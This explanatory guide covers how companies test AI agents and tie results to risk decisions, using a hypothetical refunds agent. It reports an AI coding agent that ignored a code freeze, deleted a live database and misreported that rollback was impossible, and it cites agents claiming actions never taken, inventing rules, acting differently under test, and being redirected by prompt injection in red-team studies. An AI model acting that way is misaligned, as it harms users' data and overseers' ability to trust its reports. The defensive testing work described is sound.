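# Enterprise evaluation of AI agents: linking safety tests to business risk decisions

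## What an enterprise evaluation framework is for

An enterprise evaluation framework for AI agents is a company's set of procedures for testing an agent and using the results to decide whether to deploy it, what authority to give it and how much risk to accept. The need is recent, because companies first used language models mainly to draft text that an employee read before it was used. They now connect these models to software that issues refunds, edits customer records and runs code, so a model's output can take effect before anyone reads it.

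Regulators expect companies to test AI systems but leave the method to them. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, and the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, calls for documented test sets and metrics. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, observe that neither text specifies which tests a company should run or what result is good enough. Each company has to decide both for its own agents.

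### What makes a system agentic

An agentic system, or agent for short, is an AI system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions through software tools, changing the state of other systems. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says the field has no agreed definition. The one used here is close to a global bank's definition, which Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) adopt in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*. The change of state is the important part, because an agent that misapplies a returns policy has already moved money, whereas a chatbot that misstates the policy has misinformed the customer.

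Most current agents are built around a large language model, with tools (functions the model can call, such as "look up an order"), a memory, outside sources of data and some way of planning several steps ahead. IMDA separates two properties that designers can set independently. An agent's action-space is what its tools and permissions allow it to do. Its autonomy level is how much it may do before a person reviews or approves its actions, which can range from approval of every action to an audit afterwards. An agent that can only read files but needs no approval to do so has a small action-space and high autonomy.

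Many products sold as agents have less autonomy than the name suggests. Ali and colleagues found that most of the enterprise deployments they observed were workflows, in which designers had fixed the order of the steps and the model filled in some of them. This matters to testers because the model cannot get a choice wrong at run time if designers have already made it.

### Why action changes the evaluation problem

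Unlike a wrong sentence, which a reader can discard, a wrong database entry stays in place, and other people and programs act on it. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that makes up an inventory figure, causing later steps to order too much or too little stock. Some of these errors, such as a meeting booked on the wrong day, are easier to undo than an email that has already reached an outsider. Ali and colleagues therefore want testers to label every tool before the test begins, recording what it can access or change, whether its effects are reversible and how severe they could be. Without these labels, the score would count a read-only search and a call to a payment system as equal "actions".

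Attackers can also exploit an agent's access to tools. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical company whose agent sorts support tickets. The company adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over that component, uses permissions that the agent checked only once, at start-up, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. All of this could happen while the support agent answered customers without error.

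The steps an agent takes matter as well as the result. An agent might refund the right amount to the right person without checking who was asking. The database would end up correct, but the same agent could refund an impostor next time. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often runs with good results contain faults of this kind. They used τ-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy, and ran three models (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) four times on each task. A model judge (a language model that grades another system's work) then checked the full transcripts for breaches such as breaking a policy rule, inventing a rule, or telling the customer about an action the agent never took. Depending on the model and the type of customer, 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench had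 counted as successes contained a breach.

The exact share is uncertain because the judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three models under test, and because Cao and colleagues found faults in the benchmark, including contradictory scoring, when they read 131 cases by hand. The breaches also varied in seriousness, since both an unanswered question and a broken policy counted. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) shows how large this problem can be. It found a procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had earned a perfect score on τ-bench's successor. But one very common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which few retailers would care about. El Filali and Bedar warn against tests so rigid about the order of tool calls that they fail an agent for finding another valid route. A sensible test therefore checks the steps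 that a business rule requires, such as confirming identity before reading out an address. To do that, the company needs a trace, the step-by-step record of an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and effects in one run.

The same request can also produce different runs. Language models usually pick each word with some randomness, and a small early difference can lead an agent to take different steps. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, ten times each. The simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same call, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical behaviour, the order of tool calls scored 0.87 on average, and the arguments (the values passed to a tool, such as a date or a search phrase) scored 0.69. When the order of calls was stable, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it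 was not.

Differences in the arguments, by contrast, had no clear link to failure. This may not hold for a retailer's refund tool, where one argument is an amount of money, because the arguments in these tasks mostly differed in harmless ways, such as "Alice" against "alice". The models were also older and ran at a common default level of randomness, so the figures are a poor guide to any current product. There is better evidence that runs differ at all. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) counted between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences for every ten runs on identical inputs, and found that comparisons based on a single run ranked models wrongly 29.3% of the time. One good demonstration is therefore weak evidence for choosing a supplier, and even weaker evidence for giving an agent access to a payment system.

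### Evaluation and risk assessment

Companies often confuse risk assessment with evaluation. Risk assessment means identifying possible harms, their likelihood and severity, and what the organisation will not accept. El Filali and Bedar describe it as prospective and structural, meaning that people work out in advance what could go wrong, based on the agent's permissions and the business around it. Evaluation means testing how a system behaves by running it and measuring what happens.

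Neither is much use alone. A risk assessor can see from an agent's list of tools that it could email one customer's details to another, but not whether that would happen once a day or once in ten years. El Filali and Bedar write that without evaluation, risk "remains largely declarative and symbolic", meaning that the company has documented its worries but doesn't know whether its controls address them.

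A team that tests its agent without assessing risk can accurately report that the agent completed most of its test cases, but nobody can tell from that figure whether the failures were clumsy emails or leaked addresses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that evaluation results for the most capable general-purpose models cannot express risk on their own, and that there is still little guidance on how to use them in a wider risk model. To estimate risk from a failure rate, a company also has to know how often the situation arises in its business, what each failure costs and what happens afterwards.

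### Four terms for risk

A shop's cash till can illustrate four terms that risk managers use. Inherent risk is the risk before controls are applied, here the money that would go missing if the till stood open all day and nobody counted it. A control is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as a lock, a manager's signature on large refunds or a count at closing time. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the controls in place, here the cash that still goes missing. Risk tolerance is the largest frequency or amount of a given harm that the organisation has agreed to accept. The shopkeeper may accept a small monthly shortfall because hiring a second cashier to watch the first would cost more than the missing cash.

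An agent's controls are mostly software, such as permissions that limit which tools it can call, filters that inspect its inputs and actions, and approval steps at which it waits for a person. Some are more dependable than others. A company can write in the agent's instructions that it must never refund more than a set amount, or it can configure the payment system to reject larger refunds whatever the agent requests. IMDA prefers the second kind, because a model may fail to follow an instruction but cannot use a permission it lacks. Testing shows how well the weaker controls work. If a filter stops fewer attacks in the test than its supplier promised, the residual risk is higher than the company had assumed.

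No set of controls removes all risk, as IMDA acknowledges, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. A company that sets its tolerance after seeing the evaluation results will be tempted to accept whatever level of risk the agent showed.

### What a deploying company can and cannot test

The laboratory that trained a model can examine its training data and internal workings, compare versions from different stages of training, and test it with its safeguards removed. Customers generally can't do these things, and they also have different questions to answer. El Filali and Bedar quote a definition from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, under which evaluations give early warning that a model is approaching a dangerous capability. Such evaluations suit a developer worried about what its model could do in anyone's hands, but they have little to do with whether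 a shop's agent will honour a 30-day returns window.

The deploying company knows its own policies, tools, permissions and customers, which the laboratory does not. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which grew out of workshops that the European Commission's AI Office convened, explains that these matter because risk typically depends on both the model and the context of deployment, including who has access and which platform the model is built into. A laboratory's safety results therefore give a buyer information about the model, which is one component of the deployed system.

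Only a deployer can arrange some tests, such as a test of data access at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. IMDA reports that a consultancy, Knovel Engineering, tested the company's internal agent with seven user accounts across four domains of company data. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and used indirect questions to seek information those accounts should not reach, for instance asking about a hotel's revenue from an account limited to property data. They then compared the answers with what authorised accounts received. No public benchmark could have found a leak, because the access rules existed only inside that company.

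There are usually other suppliers between the laboratory and the deployer. Public benchmarks generally compare models while holding the surrounding software fixed, but Ali and colleagues note that companies buy whole platforms and do not control their memory, tool connections or coordination software. A buyer may be unable to see what information the agent used or how the supplier stores it. The buyer can still test the platform from outside. IMDA advises buyers to ask for logs of tool calls and, if the supplier has none, to consider another product or a narrower use.

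The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. No deployer can rule this out by looking inside the model, but deployers can make the test environment resemble the real one and later check whether live behaviour matches the test results.

### The refunds agent

For example, a hypothetical retailer handles 200,000 refund cases a year, each costing $6 in staff time. It is considering an agent that would replace that cost with $0.50 in running costs per case. The agent has three tools, which let it read orders, issue refunds and send email. The company must weigh the saving against three hazards.

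- **A wrong refund.** The agent pays for an item outside the returns window, pays the wrong amount or pays twice. The average loss is $40.
- **Disclosure of another customer's data.** The agent opens the wrong order and emails its details to the person who wrote in. Each incident costs $25,000.
- **A refund triggered by prompt injection.** Prompt injection means instructions hidden in material an agent reads that cause it to act against its operator's wishes. A customer's message might contain text made to look like an order from head office to refund everything. The loss depends on how often the attacker can repeat the trick before somebody notices.

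The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out this project because the agent handles both money and personal data. IMDA is less restrictive, asking the organisation to limit what the agent can do and then judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. The retailer can follow IMDA's approach only if it has evidence about the residual risk.

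### From a harm to a decision

El Filali and Bedar describe a sequence for getting that evidence. A risk assessment yields requirements, the requirements determine which tests to run, and the results inform a decision. Monitoring extends the sequence after deployment. For a wrong refund, the sequence might run as follows.

| Step | What the company does | The refunds agent |
|---|---|---|
| Business harm | Names what could go wrong and its cost | The agent pays a refund that the policy excludes |
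| Requirement | States what must hold and how much failure it will accept | Refunds match the policy; the finance director fixes the highest acceptable error rate |
| Test | Builds situations in which the failure could occur and repeats them | Simulated customers request refunds, and some are not entitled to one |
| Evidence | Keeps the traces, the failure counts and the versions tested | The payment record shows what the agent actually paid in each run |
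| Decision | Deploys, restricts or refuses | The agent settles small refunds alone, and staff approve large ones |
| Monitoring | Checks live behaviour and reviews changes | Staff re-examine a sample of refunds and repeat the tests when the model changes |

The test needs a success predicate, a rule set before the test for determining from the final state whether a run succeeded. Here the rule would compare the payment record with the refund the policy allows. The agent's message to the customer is not sufficient evidence, because an agent can report a refund it never issued. If the policy also requires an identity check, the testers look for that step in the trace.

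The other two hazards need their own rows because their tests and acceptable limits differ. The retailer might tolerate some wrong refunds, as it presumably does from its human staff, but make the protection of customer data a gate, meaning that any disclosure during testing fails the agent regardless of its other results. The company may also need to return to the first row after monitoring begins, because live customers will make requests that no tester imagined, and some will reveal harms missing from the original list.

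## Turning business risks into test requirements

A risk register lists what could go wrong in a business, who is responsible for each risk and how much of it the company will accept. For an AI agent, each entry should also include a requirement specific enough for a tester to determine whether the agent met it.

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes an Agent Risk Register that starts from what the agent can do. Its sample register, for an agent that helps doctors with diagnoses, lists a risk, a category and an example for each capability. Access to patient records, for instance, creates the risk that the agent leaks identifiable details while summarising a case history. The test scenarios then come from the register instead of a general benchmark. To support a deployment decision, the register also needs columns for an owner, a tolerance and a measurable requirement.

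### Listing and tagging the tools

The team begins by listing every tool the agent can call and all the data those tools can reach. It should work from the agent's credentials and access settings, because a product description usually covers what the agent is meant to do and may omit what else it can do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking.

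Other agents belong on the list if this one relies on their output. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for financial institutions, stores these dependencies as a graph. When one agent fails its tests, the proposed software blocks every agent that depends on it. In the paper's simulation of 17 agents, one trade-execution agent's failure blocked six others.

Each tool then gets the three tags that Ali and colleagues recommend, for permission scope, reversibility and severity of side effects. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends rating the likelihood of a harmful action, but before testing, any such rating is mostly guesswork. The tags for the retailer's refunds agent might look like this.

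| Tool | Permission scope | Reversibility | Worst side effect of one wrong call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Every customer's orders | Nothing to undo | None until the agent passes the data on |
| Issue refunds | The retailer's payment account, any amount | Poor, since staff must ask the customer to return the money | Loss of the amount paid |
| Send email | Any address | None | Disclosure of another customer's data |

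The team should also consider what the tools can do in combination, because the $25,000 incident takes two of them. The agent can't disclose an order without first reading it, so even the read tool, which looks harmless here, contributes to the incident. The system's design can also change the tags. If the retailer held every refund in a queue overnight, staff could cancel incorrect ones before any money moved, making the refund tool largely reversible.

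### Naming the hazards

"Prompt injection" and "data leak" are too vague to test. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, breaks each risk into its source, how the agent fails and the real-world harm. It criticises earlier lists for treating prompt injection and unauthorised access as alternatives, when an injection can cause the access.

The distinction is sometimes hard to apply. *AgentDoG* treats unauthorised access as a real-world harm in its introduction and as a behaviour of the agent in a later passage. A company can avoid this problem by writing each hazard as a full sentence: "A customer's message contains hidden instructions, the agent issues a refund without checking the policy, and the retailer loses the money."

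*AgentDoG* lists eight sources, 11 failure modes and ten harms, which make 880 possible combinations. Most will not apply to a given agent, so the lists work best as prompts for a meeting between the people who built the agent and the people who run the business. The source of a wrong refund, for example, might be an out-of-date order record, a faulty tool that returns the wrong price or a mistake by the model itself. The failure modes also include inaction, and a team looking for wrong actions can easily overlook an agent that never pays a customer who is owed a refund.

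### Setting an owner, a tolerance and a requirement

The owner of a risk should be someone who would have to explain the loss and can change how the business works. An engineer may maintain a control, but shouldn't decide how much money the finance department can lose. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme, the head of the business line rates an agent's potential impact and the chief risk officer countersigns the rating. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to put risk ownership in written policy.

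Owners usually think of tolerance as an amount per year, whereas testers count failures per run. Converting one into the other requires knowing the yearly volume of work. If the retailer will accept two disclosures of customer data a year across 200,000 cases, the tolerable rate is one in 100,000 cases.

The requirement then states what the tester will observe, where, and what counts as a failure. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, provides a useful template. It defines each test scenario by where an attack enters, where testers observe its effects, the attacker's objective, the metric and the expected output. It keeps the wording of the attack separate, so testers can use new attacks without changing what the agent has to withstand.

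### Three rows for the refunds agent

The completed rows might read as follows. The tolerances are invented, but each one leads to the requirement beside it.

| Hazard | Tools | Owner | Tolerance | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads an order or the policy and pays the wrong refund, losing $40 on average | Read orders, issue refunds | Finance director | Wrong payments in 1% of cases, or $80,000 a year | In at least 99% of test cases, the payment record matches the refund the policy allows |
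| The agent opens another customer's order and emails its details, at a cost of $25,000 | Read orders, send email | Privacy director | Two incidents a year, or one in 100,000 cases | No test run sends one customer's data to another, and the order system rejects every request for an order outside the current customer's account |
| A message with hidden instructions causes the agent to pay refunds that the policy excludes | Issue refunds | Head of fraud prevention | $5,000 from any one attacker | At most 1% of injection attempts produce an excluded refund, and the payment system never pays more than $500 to one card in a day |

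The requirement in the first row covers customers who are entitled to refunds as well as those outside the policy. If it only prohibited refunds that the policy excludes, an agent that refused everyone would pass. The 99% figure applies only if the test has roughly the same mix of easy and difficult cases as live work. If testers fill the set with difficult cases, a 3% error rate in the test might be consistent with a 1% rate in live work.

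The privacy director's row has two requirements because a few thousand clean runs cannot establish a rate as low as one in 100,000. The restriction on the order system is much easier to check, because a tester can request other customers' orders through the agent's own account and see whether the system returns them. If the restriction holds, the permission scope in the list of tools also changes.

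The injection row sets limits on both the loss and the success rate because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who sends 100 messages has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The $500 limit keeps the loss within the $5,000 tolerance if the attacker has no more than ten cards and somebody notices within a day. The head of fraud prevention should record both assumptions in the register, since either could be wrong.

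### Risk categories from security agencies

A team working only from its own experience will miss hazards, so several organisations publish lists of them. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies group the risks into five categories.

- **Privilege risks** come from giving an agent more access than it needs. In the agencies' example, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool inherits that access and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made the changes.
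- **Design and configuration risks** come from how people set up the system. The agencies' support-ticket agent, which relied on permissions checked only at start-up, belongs here.
- **Behaviour risks** arise when an agent acts in ways its designers did not expect. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- **Structural risks** come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. One agent might invent a result under heavy load, and others might then accept it as fact.
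- **Accountability risks** arise when nobody can establish which component caused an action. If several agents contribute to approving a payment, incomplete logs may not show where the mistake began.

The categories overlap even in the agencies' own examples. Under behaviour risks, they describe an agent that installs software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs. It could carry out the request because it had write access across the file system and accepted requests from outside the IT team. A company could reasonably record this as a privilege risk and write a requirement about who can delete logs.

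The accountability category adds a requirement for the refunds agent that the three rows lack. The finance director cannot investigate a wrong refund unless the trace links the payment to the order and the policy the agent read. The retailer could therefore require that staff be able to reconstruct every refund in a sample using only the stored records.

### NVIDIA's contextual framework

Ghosh and colleagues base their framework on the idea that the same weakness causes different harm in different systems. They propose looking for risks in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system), where one AI agent attacks, another adds defences and a third scores the results. Another agent, with an overview of the system, would supply company policy and define the scenarios, but they left that agent for future work. The choice of scenarios depends on the system's intended use and capabilities, where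 an attack could enter and the worst outcome if it succeeded.

The team tested the method on AI-Q, an NVIDIA research assistant that searches documents and the web, then writes a report. They defined 22 scenarios, wrote 21 attacks for each and ran every attack five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. They scored each run from 0 to 1 at three stages of the assistant's work, where 1 meant the attack fully succeeded.

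Attacks that came in the user's own request scored 0.42 on average at the first stage and 0.44 in the finished report. The score for attacks hidden in retrieved material fell from 0.38 to 0.17, because later rounds of summarising removed much of the planted text. A company that tested only the finished report would see the lower figure and might not realise that the early stages were easy to manipulate.

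At least one run succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios, which the averages also don't show. When the team added instructions against inserting unrelated links and text, the average score for a group of related attacks fell by about half, but at least one attack in each scenario still fully succeeded. Because an attacker needs only one message that works, these results support the retailer's decision to limit payments in the payment system.

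The case study is less relevant to the other risks in the refunds register. AI-Q's tools were read-only, and the team tested deliberate attacks and misuse, not accidental errors, so the study has no equivalent of an agent that misunderstands a returns policy. The model judge's scores are also approximate. On a sample of 99 outputs, 76.8% of its scores matched the human graders' exactly and 98% were within half a point.

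Ghosh and colleagues also sort common agent risks into low, medium and high impact, and they rate both prompt injection and wrong arguments in tool calls as low. That rating may be fair for a research assistant that can only search, but a wrong argument could make the refunds agent pay the wrong amount. The retailer can use the list to find risks, but has to judge their severity from its own tools and costs.

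### The OWASP and MITRE threat lists

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, released a list of ten threats to agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, link most of the entries to incidents. The ten threats are:

1. goal hijacking, in which outside content redirects the agent
2. misuse of legitimate tools
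3. abuse of identities and privileges
4. compromised components from suppliers
5. unexpected execution of code
6. poisoning of memory or context
7. insecure communication between agents
8. cascading failures
9. exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. rogue agents, which act against their instructions or conceal what they do

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a larger and more technical list called ATLAS, which catalogues attackers' aims and techniques and possible defences. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies including JPMorganChase and Microsoft added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, and users can filter techniques by maturity to separate emerging threats from established ones. A small retailer could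 use OWASP's list to find gaps in its register and ATLAS to design specific test attacks.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends both organisations' lists for threat modelling, but warns that ATLAS and OWASP's older list for language models may not fully cover attacks unique to agents. The newer OWASP list and the additions to ATLAS fill some of that gap. NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems in November, with comments open until 18 December. A company can use the draft for ideas, but should not build its reporting around the categories yet because they may change.

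### Why causes and consequences do not match one to one

These lists mostly describe causes, such as an attack, a permission or a design mistake. A business register has to describe consequences, because its owners are responsible for money, customers, legal duties and keeping the business running. A finance director can't set a tolerance for "memory poisoning" without knowing what the company would lose. One cause can lead to several consequences, and several causes can lead to the same one, as with the refunds agent.

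| Cause | Money | Customers | Law | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a message | Excluded refunds | Another customer's order details reach the attacker | A reportable data breach | Refunds stop during the investigation |
| More access than the agent needs | One mistake can pay any amount | The agent can open any order | Access to data without a business need | A stolen credential forces a shutdown |
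| Wrong or outdated order data | Duplicate refunds | Entitled customers get nothing | Breaches of refund rights | Staff face a backlog of corrections |
| Incomplete traces | Staff cannot find and recover payments | The retailer cannot tell whom to notify | No evidence for a regulator | The agent stays off until staff find the fault |

Because one threat can lead to several consequences and one consequence can have several causes, a team needs to check that every consequence has a requirement and that the test cases for each requirement include all the relevant causes. If the team writes one test for each OWASP threat, it might test goal hijacking with a request for a refund and never try the same attack with a request for someone's address. If it works only from consequences, it might test for wrong refunds using honest customers and correct data, and miss those caused by an attacker or a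 faulty order record.

Ghosh and colleagues published a table assigning their 22 scenarios to risk categories to monitor coverage, but two scenarios are missing from it. Both test whether planted text can make the assistant insert links in its report, which is a known way of leaking data and one of the attacks to which AI-Q was consistently vulnerable. Someone who used the table to decide what to fix would miss them.

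### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a business for software founders. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was using the agent to build an application and had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should make no further changes. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, dates the incident to 18 July.

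According to SaaStr, the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters. It also had direct access to the live data during development, because the preview and development versions of the application used the same database. SaaStr had assumed they used separate ones. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by NDTV that an agent in development had deleted production data, which he said "should never be possible".

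Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite this as an example of a rogue agent, but it would also fit at least two other entries on the OWASP list. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives excessive privilege as one cause of tool misuse, and the agencies' guidance would probably class the shared database as a design and configuration risk. The choice of category affects what a company tests. A team worried about rogue agents might measure how often the agent obeys a freeze. It could see the agent obey in 50 runs, approve it and still lose the database on the next run.

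Testing a different requirement, that **an agent in a development session cannot change or delete live data**, would have exposed the hazard before any deletion. A tester puts a dummy record in the live database, tries to delete it from a development session using the agent's credentials, and checks whether it is still there. The model doesn't have to misbehave during the test, and one successful deletion means the test fails. SaaStr's team could have found the shared database this way in a few minutes.

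The company should also require a successful restore from backup, within a set time, before it marks any deletion as reversible. An agent's statement about its own system is poor evidence of whether a deletion can be reversed. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but that he recovered the data manually.

Replit's response focused on access. Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. According to Replit's current documentation, a published application has its own production database. In *Artificial intelligence*, heise online reported Lemkin's advice to be completely sure what data an agent can touch, which the tool list is meant to establish.

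### Using risk tiers to set the depth of testing

Testing every agent as thoroughly as one that moves money would be expensive, so companies sort agents into tiers. Banks already sort their statistical models this way by materiality, meaning how much harm a wrong result could do. Narayanan and Nagaraj adapt the idea to agents by combining three ratings into a score.

- **Impact (I)** runs from 1 to 10 and measures the greatest potential financial or operational harm. An agent that only looks up information scores 1, and one that can trade without human confirmation scores 10.
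- **Autonomy (A)** runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. At level 4, the agent escalates exceptions and nobody reviews routine actions.
- **Tool complexity (T)** adds up a weight for each tool: 0.5 for reading internal data, 1 for reading outside data, 2.5 for a reversible change and 5 for an irreversible one. The total cannot exceed 20.

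The score is R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T, with a maximum of 38. An agent with a score of at least 28.5 is in tier 1, the riskiest, and one below 15.2 is in tier 3.

The refunds agent has one tool that reads internal data (0.5) and two that act irreversibly (5 each), so T is 10.5. Suppose the retailer rates the impact at 7, and the agent's autonomy rating is 4 because it settles small refunds alone but sends large ones to staff. Then R is 0.6 × (7 × 4) + 0.4 × 10.5 = 21.0, which puts the agent in tier 2.

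| Agent | I | A | T | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-execution agent | 10 | 5 | 13.0 | 35.2 | 1 |
| Refunds agent, small refunds unreviewed | 7 | 4 | 10.5 | 21.0 | 2 |
| Document indexer with 60 read-only tools | 2 | 1 | 20.0 | 9.2 | 3 |
| Refunds agent, staff approve every action | 7 | 1 | 10.5 | 8.4 | 3 |

The document indexer shows why T is limited. Without the limit, its 60 tools would contribute 30 points, and a simple sum of the ratings would rank a harmless search tool near the top. Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula still lets a large number of tools raise the tier of some agents, although they claim that this can never happen through the number of tools alone. An agent whose impact and autonomy multiply to between 12 and 25 would be in tier 3 without tools but could reach tier 2 with enough of them.

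Under this scheme, testers must subject a tier 1 agent to prompt injection attacks, try extreme values for every tool argument, and collect at least 500 samples of its reasoning as a baseline for later monitoring. Tier 2 requires at least 200 samples and tier 3 at least 50. The only behavioural test in tier 3 is a check on the overall pattern of outputs.

The version of the refunds agent in which staff approve every action falls into tier 3, so the scheme would not require injection tests for it. But an attacker's message could lead the agent to present a fraudulent refund convincingly enough for a busy employee to approve it, which OWASP lists as exploitation of human trust. The retailer should therefore treat the tier's tests as a minimum and keep any others that its register requires.

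### The objection to multiplying ratings

Impact and autonomy are ordinal ratings, so they rank cases without measuring the distance between them. Multiplying the ratings treats an impact of 10 as twice as bad as an impact of 5, which nobody has shown. An agent with impact 8 and autonomy 2 scores 16, while one with impact 3 and autonomy 5 scores 15. If the designers had numbered the highest autonomy level 6 instead of 5, the order of the levels would be the same, but the second agent would score 18 and rank higher than the first. A result such as 35.20 therefore looks far more precise than the judgements behind it.

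The usual reply is that tiers only sort cases. The retailer uses 21.0 to decide how much testing to pay for. To estimate its losses, it would need failure rates and costs. Errors in the ratings matter only when they move an agent into a different tier. Changing either of the refunds agent's ratings by one point leaves it in tier 2, so a long argument over whether its impact is 7 or 8 would waste time.

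That reply is weaker near the tier boundaries. Another agent in the simulation, which reports a bank's capital, has an impact of 10 and a score of 29.0, just inside tier 1. With an impact of 9, it would score 26.6 and get much lighter testing. Narayanan and Nagaraj describe the limit of 20 on tool complexity as a design choice that a company should calibrate against its own operating data, and the same applies to the tier boundaries. Until a company has that data, it can change each rating by one point and, if the tier changes, use the stricter one.

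The score is also a poor way to find a wrong tag. Suppose SaaStr had scored Replit's agent while believing that its database tool affected only development data. SaaStr would have tagged the tool as a reversible change, with a weight of 2.5 instead of 5. Correcting the tag would add only one point to R, unless somebody also noticed that the impact rating was too low.

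## Choosing test methods and checking their validity

Each requirement in a risk register needs a test that can detect the failure it describes. A payment record shows a wrong refund but not a skipped identity check or a leaked address, so most agents need several test methods. The company also has to check that each method measures what it is meant to measure.

### Eight methods compared

El Filali and Bedar divide evaluation methods into automated scoring, human review and model judges. Automated scoring is cheap and repeatable, but it only works where a program can check whether an answer is right. Experts can assess almost anything, but they are too slow and expensive for continuous use, so companies mostly use their judgements to check cheaper methods. Model judges can grade large amounts of free text, but they inherit the biases of the underlying model.

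The table splits these into eight methods. The costs are rough estimates for the refunds agent, assuming $0.50 per run and $6 for an employee to read a trace, the same as the staff cost of handling a case.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | The records after a run and the correct result | Pass or fail | Skipped steps and misleading messages | Almost nothing per run, once staff have worked out the correct results |
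| Coded policy rule | The tool calls in a trace | A list of breaches | Anything the policy leaves to judgement | A few hours of programming per rule |
| Trace review | Full traces | What went wrong, and why | Rare failures, because people can read few traces | $6 per trace |
| Simulated user | A customer's goal, facts and manner | A conversation to grade | Things real customers do that the simulation doesn't | $1 per run, with a second model playing the customer |
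| Injected tool fault | Ordinary test cases plus planned errors and delays | The drop in the success rate | Faults nobody thought to inject | $0.50 per run and a few days of programming |
| Adversarial testing | An attacker's goal, a way in and a number of attempts | A success rate and a set of working attacks | Attacks the testers didn't find | $0.50 per attempt and a week or more of a specialist's time |
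| Expert review | Disputed or high-stakes cases | A reasoned judgement | Rare failures, and questions on which experts disagree | $30 per case, for 15 minutes at $120 an hour |
| Model judge | Traces and grading instructions | A flag or score for each trace | Errors the judge cannot recognise | $0.10 per trace |

The judge's cost is based on the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists this as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. Reading a 10,000-token trace would cost eight cents, and writing a 500-token verdict would cost two cents.

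For the wrong-refund requirement, the retailer mainly needs final-state checks, with simulated customers and tool faults to supply a realistic range of cases. The disclosure requirement needs a coded rule as well as the direct test of the order system's permissions. The injection requirement needs adversarial testing.

### Checks on results, rules and traces

A coded rule for the disclosure hazard could simply flag any run in which the agent read an order belonging to anyone except the current customer, whether or not an email followed. The rule doesn't interpret the email's wording, so it gives the same answer every time. A rule for damaged goods would be much harder to write, because someone has to decide whether a photograph shows damage from delivery or from use.

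Error analysis means reading traces by hand and sorting the failures into types. El Filali and Bedar consider it the most important activity in evaluation because testers can only write rules for failures they know about. They also warn against ready-made scores. ROUGE, for example, counts the words that an output shares with a reference text, and "helpfulness" ratings often record whether a reply seems useful without checking that it is correct. A polite email confirming a refund that the agent never issued could score well on both.

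The most common failures may also be the easiest for a program to catch. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models. On τ-bench, they used a model judge to look for four kinds of breach: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who tried to get around policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach for every model. A retailer that has already worked out the correct amounts can find these errors with a program instead of a model judge.

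### Simulated customers and broken tools

A simulated customer is a language model that plays someone with a goal, some facts and a way of speaking. It lets testers run thousands of conversations, including ones where the customer's next message depends on the agent's reply. It can also make mistakes, such as giving the wrong order number, so testers should read some conversations before blaming the agent for a failure.

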